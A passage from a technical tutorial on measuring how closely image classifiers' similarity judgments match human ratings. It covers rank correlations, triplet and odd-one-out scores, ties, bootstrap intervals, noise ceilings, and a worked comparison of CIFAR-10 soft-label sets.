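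Neither coefficient accounts for how large a difference people saw. The ratings of the three animal-truck pairs lie within 0.4 points of one another, so a few different raters could have reversed their order. The ratings of B with C and A with C are 1.2 points apart. Yet most of this classifier's lost score comes from the truck pairs. Correcting their order would raise rho to 0.94, while correcting the order of the animal pairs would raise it only to 0.83. With equally many images from each CIFAR-10 class, almost half the pairs combine an animal with a vehicle, so similar near-ties can make up a large part of the score. This is another reason to score the pairs within each group separately.

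Both matrices are symmetric, so the calculation should use each pair of images only once. It should also leave out the diagonal, because people and classifiers trivially agree that each image is most similar to itself. Including the four diagonal entries in the example would raise rho from 0.77 to 0.95. If one matrix contains distances instead of similarities, the researcher has to reverse the sign of the result.

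### Triplet agreement and odd-one-out accuracy

Triplet agreement is the share of questions of the form "is x more like y or more like z?" that both sources answer alike:

$$\text{triplet agreement} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y,z) \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,h_{xy} > h_{xz} \text{ and } s_{xy} > s_{xz}, \text{ or } h_{xy} < h_{xz} \text{ and } s_{xy} < s_{xz}\,\big]$$

Here $T$ is the set of questions, $h$ is a similarity from people, and $s$ is a similarity from the classifier. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Random guessing scores one half on average. Four images allow 12 questions, three for each choice of $x$, and ranking the other three images by their similarity to $x$ answers all three.

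| Image x | People's order | Classifier's order | Answered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (clear cat)** | B, C, D | B, C, D | 3 of 3 |
| **B (cat or dog?)** | A, C, D | A, C, D | 3 of 3 |
| **C (clear dog)** | B, A, D | A, B, D | 2 of 3 |
| **D (truck)** | B, C, A | C, A, B | 1 of 3 |

The total is 9 of 12, or 75%. Sucholutsky and colleagues treat the remaining share, here 25%, as an estimate of a label source's error rate, which adds the assumption that the mismatches come from that source's errors.

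For odd-one-out accuracy, Muttenthaler and colleagues take three images, find the pair with the highest cosine and count the remaining image as the classifier's odd one out. The score is the share of sets in which a person excluded the same image:

$$\text{odd-one-out accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\{i,j,k\} \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{classifier's closest pair} = \text{people's closest pair}\big]$$

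Guessing would score one third on average. The example contains four sets of three images. People and the classifier both exclude the dog from the set of three animals and the truck from the other three sets. The classifier therefore scores 4 of 4, despite its three errors.

The errors don't affect the score because an odd-one-out choice depends only on which pair is closest, not on the order of the other two. Among the three animals, both sources put A and B closest together, and the classifier's error concerns the other two pairs. Its two errors about the truck don't change the choice either, because the two animals in each set are still the closest pair. Odd-one-out accuracy therefore uses only 8 of the 12 triplet comparisons, and the classifier gets all 8 right. If it had instead made only one error, putting the doubtful animal closer to the clear dog than to the clear cat, it would have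 gotten one of the four sets wrong.

| Score | What it compares | Expected from guessing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spearman's rho** | ranks of all 6 pairs | 0 | 0.77 |
| **Kendall's tau** | 15 comparisons of two pairs | 0 | 0.60 |
| **Triplet agreement** | 12 comparisons of two pairs that share an image | 1/2 | 9 of 12 |
| **Odd-one-out accuracy** | the closest pair in each of 4 sets | 1/3 | 4 of 4 |

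The two triplet scores also work without a human similarity matrix, because a researcher can compare the classifier directly with each person's answer. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) does this with 4.58 million answers from THINGS. It reduces each model to 50 dimensions and computes accuracy separately for the half that recur most across models and for the other half, to find out which half accounts for the match with people. When people disagree about the same three images, no model can agree with all of them, so the maximum score based on individual answers is below 100%.

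### Triplet agreement as part of Kendall's tau

A triplet question compares two pairs that share an image. "Is x more like y or z?" asks whether the pair x and y is more similar than the pair x and z. Triplet agreement therefore counts concordant comparisons just as Kendall's tau does, but only among pairs with an image in common. Of the 15 comparisons in the example, three have no common image, such as whether the cat and the doubtful animal are more alike than the dog and the truck. The other 12 are the triplet questions. With $n$ images, the share of comparisons that are triplet questions is

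$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)/2}{n(n-1)(n-2)(n+1)/8} = \frac{4}{n+1}$$

This is 80% for four images but only about 4% for 100, or 485,100 of 12,248,775.

Doubling the triplet agreement and subtracting 1 puts it on the same scale as tau, so the 75% in the example becomes 0.50. Computing Kendall's tau for each row of the table of rankings, which gives 1, 1, 1/3 and –1/3, and averaging the results gives the same number. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2016), in *Kernel functions based on triplet comparisons*, use this connection to measure how similar two objects are. They rank all the objects by distance from each of the two and compute Kendall's tau between the rankings. They show that triplet answers are enough for this, even if many are missing. To score a classifier, the researcher instead compares two rankings by similarity to the same image, one from people and one from the classifier.

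All four scores summarise the same two matrices, so a mistake in collecting the ratings or choosing the layer affects all of them. Good results on all four are therefore not independent confirmations.

The scores differ in how much they rely on the rating scale. Most of the comparisons behind tau and rho involve four different images, such as whether a cat and a dog are more alike than a ship and a truck. No one made that comparison directly, so it makes sense only if a rating of 3 means the same for animals as for vehicles. Triplet agreement relies less on the scale because both ratings in each comparison involve the same image x. Even if people rated vehicles more strictly than animals, the ranking of animals by similarity to a given cat could stay the same.

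The two scores can be converted into each other only if they use the same human data and cover the same comparisons. In the full ImageNet-HSJ dataset, the network Inception-ResNetV2 matches 65.2% of the triplet answers, equivalent to 0.30 on the tau scale, but its rank correlation is only 0.02. Roads and Love computed the triplet score from people's actual choices, on screens that showed mostly near neighbours. They computed the rank correlation over all pairs of images, taking the human similarities from their embedding, which had not yet stabilized.

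### Ties

The calculations so far assume that no two pairs have the same similarity, but averages of five ratings from 0 to 6 can take only 31 values. If 4,950 pairs were spread evenly over these values, about 3% of the 12.2 million comparisons would be ties. Real ratings are likely to produce more ties because they cluster near 0 for pairs of an animal and a vehicle.

The usual version of Spearman's rho gives tied pairs the average of the ranks they occupy and then computes the Pearson correlation. Kendall's tau has several versions. Ties add nothing to $C$ or $D$ in any of them, but the versions divide by different totals:

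$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{M} \qquad\qquad \tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(M - T_h)(M - T_s)}}$$

Here $M = N(N-1)/2$ is the number of comparisons, $T_h$ is the number of ties in the human data and $T_s$ is the number in the model's. $\tau_b$ corrects for ties by leaving them out of the total. Spearman's rho, as usually computed, makes a similar correction, because ties reduce the spread of the ranks and the Pearson formula divides by that spread.

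This correction favours models that make few distinctions. Suppose a rule gives every pair of animals a similarity of 1 and every animal-truck pair a similarity of 0. The rule contains no information about which animals look alike.

| Score | Classifier | Animal-or-vehicle rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Spearman's rho, tie-corrected** | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| **Kendall's tau-b** | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| **Spearman's rho-a** | 0.77 | 0.77 |
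| **Kendall's tau-a** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Triplet agreement, half a point per tie** | 75% | 75% |
| **Odd-one-out accuracy, a third of a point per tie** | 100% | 83% |

The rule scores higher than the classifier with the tie-corrected coefficients. Without the correction, the two score the same, because the classifier gets three right and three wrong among the six comparisons that the rule leaves tied, as random guessing would on average.

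Nili and colleagues found that the correction for ties can rank a false model above the true one. They simulated noisy data for 12 people and 92 images from a similarity structure they specified. Two models based on categories scored significantly higher than this true structure with Spearman's correlation, but the true structure came first with $\tau_a$. They therefore recommend $\tau_a$ whenever some models predict ties.

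Schütt and colleagues accept that argument but prefer a version of Spearman's rho, called $\rho_a$, which Maurice Kendall had described in 1948. It is the average value of rho when a computer breaks all ties at random. A model that assigns equal similarities then does no better or worse than one that orders the same pairs arbitrarily. There is no need to draw the random orders, because the average has a simple formula:

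$$\rho_a = \frac{12\sum_i \bar{r}_i\,\bar{q}_i}{N^3 - N} - \frac{3(N+1)}{N-1}$$

where $\bar{r}_i$ and $\bar{q}_i$ are the two ranks of pair $i$, with ties given their average rank. For the animal-or-vehicle rule, the sum is 87 and $\rho_a = 4.97 - 4.20 = 0.77$.

They prefer $\rho_a$ to $\tau_a$ for practical reasons. In their simulations, the different rank correlations distinguished the models about equally well, but $\tau_a$ takes much longer to compute, which matters if a researcher repeats the calculation thousands of times. Estimating the best attainable score also requires finding the matrix that agrees best with a whole group of people. For $\rho_a$ this matrix is the average of their ranks, but for $\tau_a$ no one knows a fast way to find it.

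Ties in the human ratings matter less than ties in the models' scores. Ties in the ratings lower the maximum $\rho_a$, but only to about 0.999 if the pairs are spread evenly over 31 values. If half of all pairs had an average rating of exactly 0 and the rest had no ties, the maximum would be about 0.875. Cosines between embeddings hardly ever tie, and for every classifier without ties of its own, the tie-corrected rho is the same multiple of $\rho_a$, so both versions rank these classifiers identically.

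The choice therefore matters mainly when the comparison includes hard labels or category models. The two labels-only models for 100 clear images scored 0.50 and 0.90 with the tie-corrected rho, but their $\rho_a$ values are 0.25 and 0.81. The second is still high because the distinction between animals and vehicles determines much of the order.

Triplet scores also need a rule for ties. Giving a model half a point for each tied answer treats the tie as a guess. Skipping the model's ties would give the animal-or-vehicle rule a score of 6 out of 6, which is a stronger form of the same distortion. If people's averages tie, the researcher can drop the question for all models, because there is no human answer to match.

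### How much the score could vary

The 4,950 pairs among 100 images are not independent. Each image appears in 99 pairs, so a classifier that misplaces one image gets many pairs wrong. If the pairs were independent, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.014. At the other extreme, if all the variation in both matrices came from some images being more similar to everything than others are, the correlation would effectively compare two lists of 100 numbers, and its standard error would be about 0.10.

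The same problem affects triplets. The 4.58 million THINGS answers concern only 1,854 images, so they are not independent. If they were, the standard error for an accuracy near 50% would be 0.02 percentage points. The true uncertainty about how a model would do on other images is larger.

The standard solution is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the existing data. It must resample images, not pairs:

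1. Draw 100 images at random from the 100 in the set, putting each one back after drawing it. About 63 different images will appear, some of them several times.
2. Look up the similarities of all pairs of drawn images in both matrices. Leave out the pairs, about 50 on average, in which an image meets a copy of itself, because they would inflate the score just as the diagonal does.
3. Compute the score of every classifier on these images, and the differences between classifiers.
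4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and about two standard errors on either side of the original score give a 95% confidence interval.

Comparing two classifiers requires an interval for the difference between their scores. Both tend to do well on the same draws, so the difference may be quite certain even if their separate intervals overlap.

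Schütt and colleagues show that tests that consider only the variation between people too often find a difference between models where none exists. They simulated pairs of models that were equally good on 1,000 stimuli and ran experiments with small samples of those stimuli. A sound test should find a significant difference in at most 5% of such experiments. Tests that treated only the participants as a random sample found one in up to 60%, and the problem grew with the number of participants. Adding participants makes it more certain which model is better on the chosen stimuli, but provides no information about other stimuli. Tests that also resampled the stimuli stayed below 5%. With fewer than about 40 stimuli, the bootstrap overstated the uncertainty, which makes the test cautious.

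An interval that covers new images and new people requires resampling both. Doing this in the obvious way, by drawing images and participants at the same time, counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three bootstraps, one over people, one over images and one over both:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\,(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{images}}) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

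Suppose people contribute 0.0001 to the variance of a score, images 0.0004 and noise 0.0002. The first two bootstraps each include the noise once, so they give 0.0003 and 0.0006. The third includes it three times and gives 0.0011. The corrected variance is 2 × (0.0003 + 0.0006) − 0.0011 = 0.0007, which is the true total. The standard error is then 0.026, compared with 0.033 without the correction.

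This correction assumes that every participant provides a full similarity matrix and that the score is an average over participants. It fits arrangement studies better than the ratings of Sucholutsky and colleagues, whose participants each rated only a small share of the pairs. A researcher can still draw whole participants at random from such data and recompute the average ratings, but in each draw about 33 of the 4,950 pairs lose all five of their ratings and have to be left out. The redrawn averages are also noisier than the original ones, so the resampled scores tend to be lower than the original score. It is therefore better to compute the interval from the spread of the resampled scores than from their percentiles.

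None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs. Training the same classifier again from a different random start would produce somewhat different similarities, so comparing kinds of labels requires several trained copies for each kind.

### Testing whether there is any match at all

A permutation test checks whether a score could have arisen if the two matrices were unrelated. The researcher shuffles the order of the images in one matrix, moving rows and columns together, and recomputes the score, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the original.

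The four images in the example can be relabeled in only 24 ways, few enough to check them all. Five of these, including the original labeling, give a rho of 0.77 or more, so the p-value is 5/24, or 0.21. Shuffling the six pairs individually would be wrong, because most of the resulting orders could not come from relabeling four images. It would give a p-value of 37/720, or 0.05, which would make the match look much more convincing.

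Six of the relabelings leave the truck in place and swap only the animals. All six have a rho of at least 0.60. The highest, 0.94, comes from exchanging the clear cat and the doubtful animal, and is well above the 0.77 of the correct labeling. The classifier's score is therefore evidence that it distinguishes the truck from the animals, but not that it relates the animals to each other as people do. To test for finer structure in a larger set, a researcher can shuffle animals only among animals and vehicles only among vehicles, or images only within their class.

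Real image sets have too many relabelings to check them all, so researchers draw a random sample. *Integrative and distinctive coding of visual and conceptual object features* used 10,000 random relabelings to test the match between a matrix of visual similarity and one of conceptual similarity, both derived from people's answers. The two matrices had a $\tau_a$ of 0.01, with a p-value of 0.10. Nili and colleagues advise against the test for six or fewer images, which have at most 720 relabelings, and their software requires at least 20 images.

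This test is easy to pass, since almost any trained classifier will separate animals from vehicles. Nili and colleagues also warn against using it to compare two classifiers. Shuffling simulates the case where neither classifier is related to human judgments, but a comparison needs to test whether both are related to them equally well. The bootstrap interval for the difference can be used to test this. With eight classifiers there are 28 differences, and at the 5% level one or two would look significant by chance even if all eight were equally good, so the researcher should also correct for the number of comparisons.

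## Setting the ceiling from human reliability

A classifier whose similarities correlate at 0.60 with people's average ratings may be missing much of what people see, or it may be about as close to them as anyone could measure. Telling which is true also requires knowing how much the averages would change if different people gave the ratings.

In the following invented example, the classifier would correlate at 0.68 with the average of an unlimited number of raters. Its expected correlation with the average of a limited number of raters is lower and depends on how many people rated each pair.

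| Raters per pair | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling | Classifier's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| **3** | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| **5** | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| **10** | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| **20** | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Reliability is the correlation to expect between these averages and a fresh set collected in the same way. The noise ceiling is the score to expect from a perfect model. Every row uses the same classifier, so anyone who compared a score of 0.43 from one dataset with a score of 0.64 from another could wrongly conclude that they came from very different classifiers.

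A reliability of 0.40 for single ratings is realistic, at least for words. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had people rate how strongly various properties apply to a word. Single ratings of words shown without a sentence had a reliability of 0.40, and the average of eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84.

### Splitting the ratings in half

Researchers can estimate reliability without collecting a second set of ratings:

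1. Divide the ratings at random into two halves and average each half, so that every pair of images has two averages.
2. Correlate the two averages across all pairs.
3. Adjust the result upwards with the Spearman-Brown formula, because each half contains only half of the ratings.
4. Repeat with other random splits and take the mean of the results.

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability $r_k$ after multiplying the number of ratings by $k$, starting from a reliability of $r$:

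$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For two equal halves, $k$ is 2. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched for the odd object in an array, which takes longer when the objects look alike. The average response times of the even-numbered and odd-numbered participants correlated at 0.91 across 496 pairs of objects. The formula raises this to 0.95 for all 16 people. The formula can also start from the reliability of a single rating. For five raters with a single-rating reliability of 0.40, it gives 5 × 0.40 / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.77.

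### From reliability to a ceiling

Suppose each average rating is the sum of a true similarity and a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance that comes from the true similarities:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} \qquad\qquad \text{noise ceiling} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

The ceiling is higher than the reliability because both sets of ratings contain errors, whereas a perfect model has none. With a reliability of 0.77, the ceiling is 0.88.

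Split-half reliability limits the share of variance explained ($R^2$), but people often treat it as the highest possible correlation. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on researchers who make this mistake. In the example, a classifier with a correlation of 0.80 would seem to have exceeded the maximum of 0.77, although the correct maximum is 0.88.

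Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what it would be without rating errors. This is the correction for attenuation:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}}} = \frac{0.60}{0.88} \approx 0.68$$

The correction makes scores from different datasets more comparable. It doesn't change the ranking of classifiers scored against the same ratings, since it divides all their scores by the same number. It also doesn't correct for noise in the training labels, because that noise affects the classifier itself.

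The correction assumes that different people's errors are independent of one another and unrelated to the true similarities. The reliability must also be calculated from the same pairs as the score, so a researcher who scores pairs of animals separately needs a separate ceiling for them. Suppose the errors in single ratings have a variance of 3, and the true similarities have a variance of 2 across all pairs. Averaging five ratings reduces the error variance to 0.6, so the reliability is 2/2.6, or 0.77. If the true variance among the animal pairs is only 0.5, their reliability is 0.5/1.1, or 0.45, and the ceiling falls from 0.88 to 0.67.

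The correction is only approximate for rank correlations, because the same rating error can move a pair past hundreds of others where the ratings are crowded and past none where they are sparse. If the true similarities, the errors and the classifier's values are all normally distributed, the corrected rank correlation in the example is within about 0.002 of the true one. Real ratings that pile up near 0 could make the correction less accurate. To check, the researcher can treat similarities from any model as the truth, add errors of a realistic size, and see whether the procedure recovers the true rank correlation.

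### Comparing each person with the group

When every participant provides a full similarity matrix, as in arrangement studies, the researcher can score a classifier against each person separately and average the results. Nili and colleagues proposed a lower and an upper bound on the best possible average score. For the lower bound, the researcher correlates each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's and takes the mean of these correlations. For the upper bound, the researcher does the same but includes the person's own matrix in the average.

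If single ratings have a reliability of 0.40, a perfect model should correlate at √0.40, or about 0.63, with each person's ratings. The two bounds approach this value as the group grows.

| People | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound if the ratings were pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| **12** | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| **50** | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.14 |

The lower bound is too low because the average of the other people's judgments still contains errors. The upper bound is too high because the average includes each person's own errors, so the calculation partly compares those errors with themselves. In groups of 12, the size Guo and colleagues used for each set of faces, the bounds differ by 0.08 at this level of reliability.

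The last column equals $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ people. Tan and Deng (2026) confirmed this in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, using brain recordings from 61 people who looked at photographs of streets. The recordings could contain no information about a photograph before it appeared. For that period, the lower bound was correctly 0.000, but the upper bound was 0.128, which equals $1/\sqrt{61}$ to three decimal places. An upper bound above zero is therefore not evidence that people agree.

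Tan and Deng express their scores as percentages of the lower bound, which makes the models look slightly too good. Their best model reached 51%. As a check, they corrected for attenuation. The average matrices of two halves of the participants correlated at 0.578, which the Spearman-Brown formula raises to 0.732 for the whole group. The same model's correlation with the group average was 0.390, or 0.456 after correction (0.390/√0.732).

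The ceiling has to be based on the same kind of judgments as the score, either averaged or individual. The classifier in the first table scores 0.60 against the averages of five people and 0.43 against individuals. Dividing 0.60 by the single-person ceiling of 0.63 would give 0.95 and make the classifier look almost perfect.

### Majority votes for triplets

For triplet choices, several people have to answer the same question so that the researcher can check how often each person's answer matches the majority of the others. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applied this method to choices between two sentences. Ten people judged each pair, so the other nine always produced a clear majority. With three options or an even number of others, votes can tie, and a tie should earn part of a point, as it does for a model.

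Putting the person's own vote back in gives an upper bound, which can be far too high in small groups. If five people pick the odd one out at random, the most popular option gets 56% of the votes on average. With 25 people, it still gets about 43%. Leaving out the person's own vote gives the correct 33% on average in both cases.

The best-known ceilings for similarity come from THINGS. Hebart and colleagues report 68.9%, 68.7% and 67.7% for three sets of 1,000 odd-one-out triplets, with 25 or 40 answers per triplet and an uncertainty of about 1.1 percentage points. Avitan and Golan used a similar figure, 67.8%, in their simulations. Guessing gives 33.3%, so the usable range is about 35 points wide, and a network with 51% accuracy is about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

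These ceilings apply to random triplets drawn from many different kinds of objects. People would probably agree less about triplets of ambiguous animals, so a researcher can't use the THINGS ceiling for them.

### When each person rates only a few pairs

In Sucholutsky and colleagues' experiment, each participant rated about 80 of the 9,900 pairs. If the pairs were assigned at random, two participants had on average only 0.65 pairs in common (80 × 80 / 9,900). The upper and lower bounds cannot be calculated because no participant has a full similarity matrix to compare with the group's.

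Filling in missing similarity values is risky. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, simulated incomplete similarity matrices with a known underlying structure. When they replaced the missing values with medians, or with estimates from similar items, the structure was harder to recover than when they left the values empty.

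Splitting the participants into two groups also wastes data. If each pair has five ratings, all five will come from the same group for about 1 in 16 pairs, so roughly 620 of the 9,900 pairs would drop out. It is better to split the ratings within each pair, randomly assigning two to each half and leaving out the fifth. If the two halves correlate at 0.57, Spearman-Brown with $k = 2.5$ gives 0.77 for all five ratings.

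The spread of the ratings within each pair provides another estimate that needs no splitting:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V - s^2/k}{V}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the average ratings across pairs, $s^2$ is the average variance of the ratings within a pair, and $k$ is the number of ratings per pair. In the earlier example, $V$ is 2.6, $s^2$ is 3 and $k$ is 5, so the reliability is (2.6 − 3/5)/2.6, or 0.77 again. Maier and colleagues recommend the equivalent calculation for averaged brain recordings.

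Kolling and colleagues had a similar problem with their word ratings. Their 921 participants gave only about 13 ratings each, and each item received 8 to 20. The researchers drew eight ratings per item at random and computed the intraclass correlation, which also compares the variance within items with the variance between them. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the results.

If researchers standardise each person's ratings to correct for differences in how people use the scale, they should estimate reliability from the standardised ratings and score the classifier against them.

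### Errors that people share

All these methods treat whatever people agree on as true similarity. If everyone makes the same error, the ceiling is too high, and a classifier can raise its score by reproducing the error.

This nearly happened to Tan and Deng. They reanalysed an experiment that showed the street scenes in two blocks, divided the same way for every participant. The recordings differed between blocks, possibly for reasons unrelated to the scenes. A matrix indicating only which scenes shared a block scored 0.22, or 78% of the lower bound. Removing each block's average response reduced that score to about zero and the lower bound from 0.281 to 0.193.

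In a rating experiment, the same thing could happen if everyone rated the vehicles first, while they were still getting used to the scale. Giving each participant a different random order prevents this, but it would not help against a misleading caption that everyone saw.

### Lasting differences between people

Both errors that people don't share and real differences in how they see the images lower the ceiling. Suppose 40% of the variance in single ratings comes from views that everyone shares, 25% from each person's lasting views, and 35% from momentary errors. Two people's ratings would correlate at 0.40, and the same person's ratings on two occasions would correlate at 0.65. A classifier with one fixed set of similarities could reach a correlation of at most √0.40, or 0.63, with a single person's ratings, while a model adapted to that person could reach √0.65, or 0.81.

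The THINGS data suggest that lasting differences between people are substantial. Participants who saw the same triplet twice gave the same answer 86.3% of the time, but they agreed with the majority of other people only about 68% of the time. The real gap is probably wider, because matching a majority is easier than matching one other person's answer. If the answers to a triplet split 68/16/16, two people chosen at random agree only 51% of the time. However, the repeats came so soon that some participants may have remembered their first answer, so Hebart and colleagues treat 86.3% as an upper bound.

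*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on repeated questions. Higashi trained a model on some people's odd-one-out choices among faces, then adapted it to new people using just 20 of each person's answers. The adapted model predicted 65.0% of their other answers correctly, compared with 58.8% for a model that treated everyone alike. In a second dataset, 1,682 people had arranged faces on a screen, and adapting the model raised its correlation with a person's unseen arrangements from 0.295 to 0.338. As with the digit models that Wei and colleagues adjusted to each person, momentary errors can't explain these gains.

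For faces, giving each person different weights on the same dimensions was generally enough to model how people differed, and modeling more complicated differences added little. This fits the view that similarity is distance in a shared space whose dimensions each person weights differently. But the size of the differences varies with the images and the task. In another set of face triplets, on which people agreed closely, adapting the model to individuals raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

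*Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences for photographs of everyday scenes. Eight people each arranged the same 100 photographs. The researchers then fitted the feature weights of DreamSim, a model trained on many people's similarity judgments, to one person at a time. On photographs left out of the fitting, the model's correlation with that person's arrangement rose for all eight people, from an average of 0.245 to 0.314. This is weaker evidence than Higashi's because the study compared each fitted model with the original DreamSim rather than with a version fitted to the other seven people. Some of the gain may therefore come from adapting the model to the task instead of the person.

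The usual ceiling still works for an ordinary classifier, which has only one set of similarities for everyone. But the gap between the ceiling and 1 doesn't measure carelessness, and a model adapted to individuals may exceed the ceiling. For such a model, even the upper bound from comparing each person with the group can be too low. In simulations by Maier and colleagues where the brain recordings truly differed, this bound fell below the real ceiling once there were about eight recordings.

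Lasting differences also affect the ceiling for averages. With the variance shares above, the average of five people has a reliability of 0.77 if five new people provide the second set of ratings. If the same five people rate the pairs again, their lasting views recur, which raises the reliability to 0.87 and the ceiling from 0.88 to 0.93. Maier and colleagues show that split-half estimates miss this increase, though the shortfall shrinks as the number of people grows. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the corrected score, capped at 1. In the example, the range is 0.60 to 0.68.

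A benchmark normally concerns people in general, so 0.88 is the more suitable ceiling for a classifier that has not been refitted to human ratings. If the researcher has refitted it to ratings from the same five people, it may have learned their particular judgments, and a score above 0.88 would not be surprising.

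## A worked case: eight kinds of CIFAR-10 labels scored against similarity ratings

A noise ceiling allows for errors in people's similarity judgments, but the labels that classifiers learn from also come from people and contain errors. Sucholutsky and colleagues compared eight sets of labels for the same CIFAR-10 photographs by how well each set reproduces the similarities people see. Their study, which appeared at the 2023 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, combines a theory of what labels can reveal about similarity with a test on real annotations.

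### Counting the comparisons in a label

In the theory, every image and every class centre has a position in a hidden space. Sucholutsky and colleagues measure how much labels reveal about these positions by counting triplet constraints, which are statements of the form "x is closer to y than to z". Here x, y and z can each be an image or a class centre.

Suppose $n$ images fall evenly into $k$ classes. Hard labels then yield constraints in two ways:

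- Each image is closer to the centre of its own class than to the other $k-1$ centres, which gives $n(k-1)$ constraints.
- Each centre is closer to the $n/k$ images in its class than to the $n - n/k$ images outside it. This gives $(n/k)(n - n/k)$ constraints per class, or $n^2(1 - 1/k)$ for all $k$ classes.

The total for hard labels is

$$T_H = n(k-1) + n^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

A soft label ranks all the classes for an image, which settles $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. The $n$ labels together also rank the images by how much probability each one gives to a class, which settles $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons per class. The total for soft labels is

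$$T_S = \frac{nk(k-1)}{2} + \frac{kn(n-1)}{2} = \frac{kn(k+n-2)}{2}$$

Any three of the $n+k$ points allow three questions, so there are $3\binom{n+k}{3}$ possible constraints. For 100 images and ten classes, that is 647,460.

| Labels | Comparing classes for one image | Comparing images for one class | Total | Share of all possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | 900 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1.5% |
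| **Soft** | 4,500 | 49,500 | 54,000 | 8.3% |

The advantage of soft labels depends on the number of images per class. With one image per class, soft labels supply about a quarter of all possible constraints regardless of the number of classes, while the share from hard labels falls from 5.3% with ten classes to 0.5% with 100. With many images per class, both shares shrink in proportion to $1/n$, and Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of label then carry comparable amounts of information. This may explain why hard labels work well for very large datasets. But with ten classes and many images, soft labels still supply about 5.6 times as many constraints as hard labels.

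These counts only roughly measure how much information labels give about similarity. Of the 647,460 possible constraints, 485,100 involve three images, as human triplet judgments do. Labels provide none of these directly, because every constraint from a label involves a class centre. The constraints also overlap heavily. A choice among ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so 100 hard labels carry at most 332 bits even though they yield 9,900 constraints.

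Some constraints can even be false. The theory defines the soft label of an image from its distances $d_c$ to the class centres:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{-d_c}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, with centres 4 units apart. An image halfway between them is 2 units from each centre, and its label is 0.50 cat. An unusual cat that lies 2.5 units from the cat centre, on the side away from the dogs, has a label of 0.98 cat. The labels suggest that the unusual cat is closer to the cat centre than the halfway image is, although it is further away.

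Sucholutsky and colleagues therefore checked the theory with simulated data. They generated 3 to 90 points around 3 to 90 class centres, in spaces of 5, 25 or 125 dimensions, and derived both kinds of label from the distances. They then reconstructed the similarities from the constraints and compared them with the true ones using Spearman's rho. As predicted, the reconstructed similarities tended to be more accurate when a larger share of the constraints was available. They also tried shortening the soft labels. Keeping only the few largest probabilities for each image worked better than dropping the same classes for every image, which suggests asking annotators only about the likeliest classes.

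### How the eight sets came about

All eight sets cover the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10's test set.

| Label set | Question to annotators | Answers per image | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard labels** | – | – | 1 for the class listed in CIFAR-10 |
| **CIFAR-10H** | Which of the ten classes is it? | about 51 | share of votes for each class |
| **CIFAR-10DS** | How well does each class fit? | about 10 planned | slider values for all ten classes |
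| **CIFAR-10S+hard** | Which one or two classes are likeliest, and which are impossible? | about 6, for 1,000 images | annotators' probabilities; hard labels for the other 9,000 images |
| **CIFAR-10S+dense** | the same | the same | the same, but with the top two slider values for the other 9,000 |
| **CIFAR-10T** | How typical is it of its class? | about 35 | typicality for that class, the rest spread evenly |
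| **Smoothing, low** | – | – | hard label with about 5% spread evenly |
| **Smoothing, high** | – | – | hard label with about 20% spread evenly |

The votes in CIFAR-10H come from an experiment in which 2,571 people each classified 200 images. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* describes the task as clicking one of ten class names around the picture as quickly and accurately as possible. The experimenters removed the votes of 14 people who did badly on obvious images, which left 511,400 votes.

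For CIFAR-10DS, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave annotators ten sliders, one for each class, from 0 ("not at all matching") to 1 ("completely matching"). They aimed for ten people per image, which would give a million slider settings, but they report only "over 500,000 judgments". If each setting counts as one judgment, the number of people per image may have been closer to five.

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) created CIFAR-10S in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*. They wanted to learn from each annotator's uncertainty, which a single vote cannot express. If all 51 annotators were 51% sure that an image showed a cat and 49% sure that it showed a dog, they would all vote for cat. The 248 participants gave the most probable class and its probability, could do the same for a second class, and ticked any classes that the image definitely did not show. If someone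 gave 70% to truck and 20% to automobile, the remaining 10% went to the classes they had not ruled out. Most of the 1,000 images had high-entropy labels in CIFAR-10H.

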